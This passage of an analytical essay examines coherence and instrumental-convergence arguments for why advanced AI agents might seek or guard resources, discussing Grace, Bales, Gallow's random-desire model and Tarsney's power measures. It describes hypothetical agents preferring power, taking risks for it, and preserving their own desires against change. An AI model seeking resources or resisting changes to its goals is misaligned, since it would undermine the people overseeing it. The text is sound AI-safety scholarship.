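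Shah replied in the discussion under the AI Impacts essay that the argument works if an agent cares about things and those things are fairly simple. He objected to inferring that an agent must care about things because it is intelligent. He thought it was questionable at best whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Expert systems might not care about anything either, and it had not been obvious to him in advance that they could never lead to general intelligence.

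Grace then distinguished having weak goals, meaning some drive toward something at least sometimes, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence arguments could explain how an agent moves from weak goals to strong ones, and that the pressure toward coherence probably disappears for an agent with no goals. Neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is for agents in between.

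Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have the preferences Grace describes. Grace suggests that a preference is something inside the agent that tends to favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again defines it by behavior. Ngo compared utility to the health points that characters have in video games. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but those theorems wouldn't help a doctor design an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that a theorem that let doctors compare injuries on one scale would be a great advance even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but not that it would help them understand a liver.

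The gym example still holds despite Ngo's objection if we know how the program works. A developer might find that the program stores a separate price for each membership and that the prices conflict. But we don't have that kind of information about an unknown future system.

Grace's argument doesn't rely on instrumental convergence to establish C1. She builds Assistant-Bot's preference for money into the example, and she expects real systems with anything like preferences to start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. She does assume that the program cares about memberships and money rather than the order in which it accepts offers. She grants that an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no internal pressure to change.

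### Which preference should give way?

An incoherent agent may have no more reason to become coherent than to become less so, even if it has ordinary wants. Grace concedes in a footnote to the AI Impacts essay that she isn't sure an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

Suppose an agent values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. It buys an apple for $2 and sells it for $1. By its own valuations, neither trade made it worse off, but it now has a dollar less. If things of equal value can stand in for each other, then the agent values $1 the same as $2 and losing a dollar doesn't matter to it, which contradicts its preference for more money over less.

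The agent could remove the conflict by settling on one price for apples, or by ceasing to care about money. We can call only the first change a repair if we give the preference for money priority over the others, just as we had to prioritize one preference in the case of Omohundro's driver. A coherence argument therefore needs a stronger form of C1, in which the agent prefers more money and treats that preference as a reason to revise others.

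Bales describes a similar problem for an AI that designs its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it gives the successor a consistent ranking of A over B over C, the successor will pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor will pay for a worse outcome. Any other consistent strict ranking would also conflict with at least one of the original preferences.

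There may be practical reasons to keep one preference over another. If the program uses its preference for money in thousands of trades and its valuation of apples in only two, keeping the preference for money takes less rewriting. The owner may also decide which preference to keep. In Grace's example, an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and then finds that the AI has bought one for $15 because it was Tuesday. The AI sees no problem with its preferences, but the owner has a reason to change them. Neither reason assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility, and neither follows from the conflict between its preferences.

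An agent might also prevent a particular loss without becoming consistent. One commenter on the essay suggested that when a money pump is narrow, an easy workaround may be better than coherence. The apple buyer could adopt a rule against selling anything on the day it bought it. That would stop the immediate loss but leave both valuations in place, and the buyer would have less reason to fix them.

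### What competition and training select for

Competition and selection by designers can remove waste that the agent doesn't mind, as evolution can in Omohundro's account. The important resource is therefore whatever keeps agents running or causes people to copy them, such as capital for a trading firm, food for a bacterium, or a score for a program in training. Grace expects competition to favor consistency in how agents value the resources they need to survive, which is much narrower than consistency in everything.

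The penalty for inconsistency under competition depends on the other agents present. According to *Agency and Coherence*, a population of coherent agents will exploit incoherent ones, whereas an environment without agents produces traps only by accident.

For example, suppose two trading programs start with equal capital. One has circular preferences and loses 3 percent of its capital whenever the right three offers come up in a row. The other never loses anything this way, but it spends 0.05 percent of its capital each round on the computing it needs to stay consistent.

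| Environment | Capital left with circular preferences | Capital left with consistent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The three offers come up by chance once in 100 rounds; 1,000 rounds | 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% | 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61% |
| A rival makes the three offers every round; 100 rounds | 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5% | 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95% |

In the first environment, selection favors the inconsistent program, because the computing uses more capital than the occasional loss does. This is a numerical example of Bales's comparison of costs and benefits. In the second environment, the circular program is nearly bankrupt after 100 rounds.

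*Agency and Coherence* adds that developers generally train a machine learning model in isolation, repeatedly adjusting it to do better on its training data. This training exerts some pressure toward coherence, but less than a world full of exploiters would. Like evolution, it responds only to behavior in situations that occur, and Bales suggests that a trained system might approximate an expected-utility maximizer mainly in environments similar to its training. For example, a program that never encounters quinces during training can keep a circular preference involving them.

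The result also depends on what the score measures. If a program earns points for the money it has at the end, training favors programs that don't lose money. But if the score rewards reproducing the recorded choices of people who made the usual choices in the Allais experiment, training will teach the program to pay both pennies. The argument from selection works without assuming that the agent cares about outcomes, but selection promotes thrift only when survival or the score depends on outcomes.

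In 2023 there was little evidence that greater capability brings greater coherence. Marginal Revolution's *Are smarter entities more coherent?* (2023) drew attention to an essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that compared animals, people, organizations and machine learning models. His results suggested that smarter entities tend to be less coherent. He used "incoherence" to mean acting in ways that don't pursue any consistent goal, which isn't quite the same as being open to a money pump. A person torn between two careers may not pursue either consistently, yet never make a series of trades that loses money and gains nothing.

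Bales suggests that such a pattern could arise because more intelligent agents can notice finer differences and form preferences about them, which leaves more room for those preferences to conflict. He mentions that many animals at least approximately satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory that humans violate. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* asks which environments and training objectives select for coherence, how strongly they do so, and whether systems become more coherent as developers scale them up. It favors the view that values are context-dependent influences on decisions.

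A defender of coherence arguments can appeal to selection without assuming expected utility or instrumental convergence. If capital determines which trading firms survive, the surviving firms will tend not to waste capital in the situations they have faced, whatever goals their programs have. Predicting that they will also avoid waste in an unfamiliar situation requires a further reason. That reason could be that the system now has the resource as a goal, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Selection may produce such a goal, but the survival of thrifty systems doesn't prove that it has.

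### Means and ends without expected utility

An agent could also guard resources because it has goals and does what is needed to achieve them. Bales suggests that whether advanced AI systems fit a precise mathematical model may matter less than whether they are, in some broad sense, goal-directed and good at choosing means. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an account of human planning along these lines in 1987. He argued that someone who intends to buy a soda has a reason to form further intentions, such as to bring a wallet. This reasoning requires a goal and some beliefs about how to achieve it, but no utility function.

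It doesn't guarantee much interest in resources, though. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia can use whatever the trip requires, but stopping to gather more resources would be irrational, because it would delay the milk.

Taking the means to an end doesn't rule out waste either. Suppose two equally fast routes lead to the store, but one uses one unit of fuel and the other uses three. Sia can achieve its goal by either route. To exclude the three-unit route, we need a further condition, for example that an agent never chooses a plan if another would serve all its ends at least as well and one of them better. If Sia needs the fuel for a second delivery tomorrow, this condition rules out the three-unit route.

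This condition is much weaker than expected-utility maximization. It doesn't mention probabilities, and someone can meet it without being able to compare a career in law with one in medicine. A coherence argument that starts here is therefore not circular. But for an agent whose ends require the resource, the condition nearly restates C3, so it can't serve as independent evidence that capable agents avoid waste. It also constrains an agent only if the agent's ends are outcomes, such as delivered milk, and not the driving itself.

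Gallow draws much the same distinction as Thorstad. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. People have suggested to him that acquiring resources would take a superintelligence much less effort. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about what the agent wants.

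The same answer applies to keeping resources. It seems to us that an agent loses nothing by refusing a trade, but it could dislike refusing. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's desires can't rule this out, and Gallow tries to work out what that person can still predict.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

In Gallow's model, a world is one of finitely many ways things could turn out. D(W) measures how well world W satisfies Sia's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that Sia does A. Gallow assumes Sia maximizes expected utility, with D as its utility function. He then treats the values of D as random. Every world has the same expected value μ, values above μ are as likely as values equally far below it, and learning the value of one world reveals nothing about the values of the others.

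Much depends on how much detail a world includes. In what Gallow calls a small-world decision, two different actions could lead to the same world. In a grand-world decision, they never do, because each world includes a record of what Sia did, which Sia may care about. Gallow prefers grand worlds because real agents live in one, and he wants the model to allow for an AI that most wants to calculate digits of π and doesn't want to take time off to seize resources.

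His basic result is that for any two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The difference between their expected utilities is

Z = Σ D(W) · [P_A(W) − P_B(W)]

Reflecting every D(W) about μ, which turns it into 2μ − D(W), gives a new set of desires that is just as likely as the old one. Since the probabilities for each action add up to 1, the terms with μ cancel and Z becomes −Z. So every set of desires that favors A has an equally likely counterpart that favors B.

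With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to have the highest expected utility. Suppose that one action leads to a known world, another leads to one of two equally likely worlds, and a third leads to one of four. If the values of all the worlds come from the same normal distribution, Sia chooses these actions with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. Averaging over several worlds brings an action's expected utility closer to μ, so the action is less likely to be either the best or the worst.

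Gallow therefore finds a bias toward actions that leave less to chance, but this bias doesn't obviously favor gathering resources or improving one's own mind. Sia may not know what it will do once it is smarter, for instance. The bias is also limited, because in a grand-world decision with n actions, Sia chooses each with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or at least 25 percent when there are three.

A second bias favors actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and has to take the last if it has refused the others. If all the prizes have the same distribution of values, the first is the best with probability 1/5, so Sia waits with probability 4/5.

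Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will be able to choose between a and b if it keeps its present desires, but is sure to choose a if it changes them. Keeping them gives it access to two worlds, and changing them gives it access to one. If Sia's values for these three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3, even though it might enjoy having different ones.

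An option that leaves an agent more later choices can also be more likely to kill it. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one of its possible plans begins with the safe option, and the rest begin with a round of roulette. Other things equal, if Sia sticks to whichever plan looks best at the start, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

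Applying the model to money shows why the model can't support C1. Suppose Sia has two dollars, enough to buy any one of an apple, a pear or a quince. If it burns one dollar, it has enough for only the quince. There are then three worlds in which Sia keeps the dollar and one in which it burns it. If the values of these four worlds come from the same distribution, Sia keeps the dollar with probability 3/4. But if Sia has ten dollars and can burn one, it can buy any of the three fruits either way. There are now three worlds in which it keeps the dollar and three in which it burns it, so Sia is equally likely to do either.

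In the second case, half of the possible agents prefer having burned the dollar. They care about the burning itself, so they aren't wasting anything. Even assuming expected-utility maximization, Gallow doesn't find that most agents want resources as such, so his conclusion is too weak to support the resource premise. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random desires, and he thinks we need empirical work to find out what desires, if any, they will have.

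### Tarsney's measures of power

Tarsney reaches more favorable results with a different model. His agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of finitely many final outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent's power depends on which lotteries it can bring about from its current position.

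The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random and depends only on the final outcome. The distribution it is drawn from treats all outcomes alike, doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and gives probability zero to an agent that values every outcome equally. The agent breaks ties at random.

Tarsney compares positions in four ways and proves how likely such an agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions.

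| What the more powerful position offers | Probability that the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and some more | more than 1/2 |
| lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction | 1 |
| a copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabeled, and some more | at least 1/2 |
| a relabeled copy, with room beyond it in every direction | more than 1/2 |

The choice about the second dollar is an example of the first row. Keeping the dollar allows the agent to get any of the three fruits or any gamble among them, while burning it guarantees a quince. With probability 2/3, the agent likes the apple or the pear best and keeps the dollar. Otherwise it likes the quince best and chooses at random, so the total probability of keeping the dollar is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. This is higher than Gallow's 3/4 because Tarsney's agent can't care about the burning itself.

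As in the power-seeking theorems, the tenth dollar gives the agent no new options, so the agent burns it half the time and loses nothing.

The second row of the table comes closest to the resource premise. Suppose a robot can pick any of three outcomes and bring it about with probability 0.6, with the other two equally likely if it fails. An extra unit of energy raises its chance of success to 0.9. If u₁ is the utility of its favorite outcome, and u₂ and u₃ are the utilities of the others, the energy increases its expected utility by

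0.3 · u₁ − 0.15 · (u₂ + u₃) = 0.3 · [u₁ − (u₂ + u₃)/2]

This is positive unless the robot values all three outcomes equally, so a robot with any preference among them wants the energy. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can be all-purpose resources of this kind, though he admits that it takes quite a bit of idealization to suppose that a resource helps with every end.

If it does, his conclusion is strong enough for C1. It can't support C1 without circularity as it stands, because he assumes expected-utility maximization.

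However, the robot example needs only a weaker assumption. With the extra energy, the robot has a 90 percent chance of its favorite outcome and a 95 percent chance of avoiding its least favorite. Without the energy, those chances are at most 60 and 80 percent. Anyone who ranks the three outcomes and prefers better chances of better outcomes would want the energy, even if they make inconsistent choices in the Allais experiment. As with the power-seeking theorems, an argument from this weaker assumption to C1 avoids the circularity, but it still requires the agent to rank outcomes and care about nothing else.

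Tarsney's results also concern what an agent would give up for power. Suppose one position is worth 0.9 to the agent and another 0.8, and that trying for the first carries a probability p of an outcome worth 0. The agent takes the risk if

0.9 · (1 − p) > 0.8

which requires p to be below 1/9. An agent that gains a smaller advantage from the first position will accept less risk. Knowing that an agent wants a resource therefore doesn't tell us how far it will go to get it, which is the gap that Thorstad sees between Goal Pursuit and its catastrophic version.

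An agent often has to choose between different kinds of power. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one of them and face equal chances of the other three. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If the agent assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to each of the others, its expected utility is 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. If it assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to each of the others, its expected utility is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second.

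Tarsney uses examples like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power predicts the choices of agents with unknown goals. The same problem can arise with resources if one resource protects against disasters and another improves the chance of a great success. Someone designing a money pump for an unfamiliar agent could not tell which resource the agent would mind losing more.

He expects the results to be more useful when applied to agents with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximizer. He thinks the results may be relatively uninformative in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near absolute power and seeking power has significant drawbacks.

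Tarsney leaves out preferences about actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so agents might on balance still be more likely to choose power. But if agents can have such preferences, no resource is certain to appeal to every agent with a preference among outcomes. The robot that was sure to want the extra energy might refuse it because it dislikes collecting energy.
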